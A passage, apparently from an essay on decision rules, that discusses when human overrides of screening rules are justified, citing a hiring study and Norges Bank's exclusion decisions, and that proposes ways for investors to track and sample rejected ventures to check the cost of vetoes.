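People who override a rule are often wrong about which cases are exceptions. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The Canadian inventions offer weaker evidence of the same problem. When the experts departed from the model of their own judgments, they did little better than a coin toss.

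An override should therefore be based on a fact that the rule didn't take into account, such as a signed licence in the sensor company's case, rather than on a partner's enthusiasm. The partner should write the reason down before the committee meets, and someone who isn't championing the deal should check it.

Norges Bank's old rules came close to this. In at least 17 of roughly 120 cases between 2015 and 2025, the Bank chose a milder measure than the Council had recommended. It had to explain each departure publicly and could set a time limit. In 2024, the Bank received a recommendation to exclude the French companies Bolloré and Compagnie de l'Odet over human rights risks, but instead gave itself up to two years to persuade them to change. It excluded them in 2025 after attempting dialogue.

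### Keeping track of the rejects

NBIM can estimate what its vetoes cost because the companies it rejects still have a share price. Investors in private companies have to build their own record. For every rejection, they should note which veto caused it, whether the venture would have passed without it, and the scores the venture had received by then. Checking each year whether the rejected ventures had raised new funding, been sold or closed would show which vetoes led them to reject companies that do well.

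An investor can also check a time-saving veto more quickly by sending a random sample of the rejects to full review. Reviewing 50 of the 600 rejected applications would take 250 hours, a small part of the 3,000 saved. If none of the 50 deserves a meeting, the share of all rejects that do is probably below 6 percent, though that could still mean more than 30 ventures. If five deserve one, the veto is probably turning away about 60 such ventures, and the investor should loosen or drop it.
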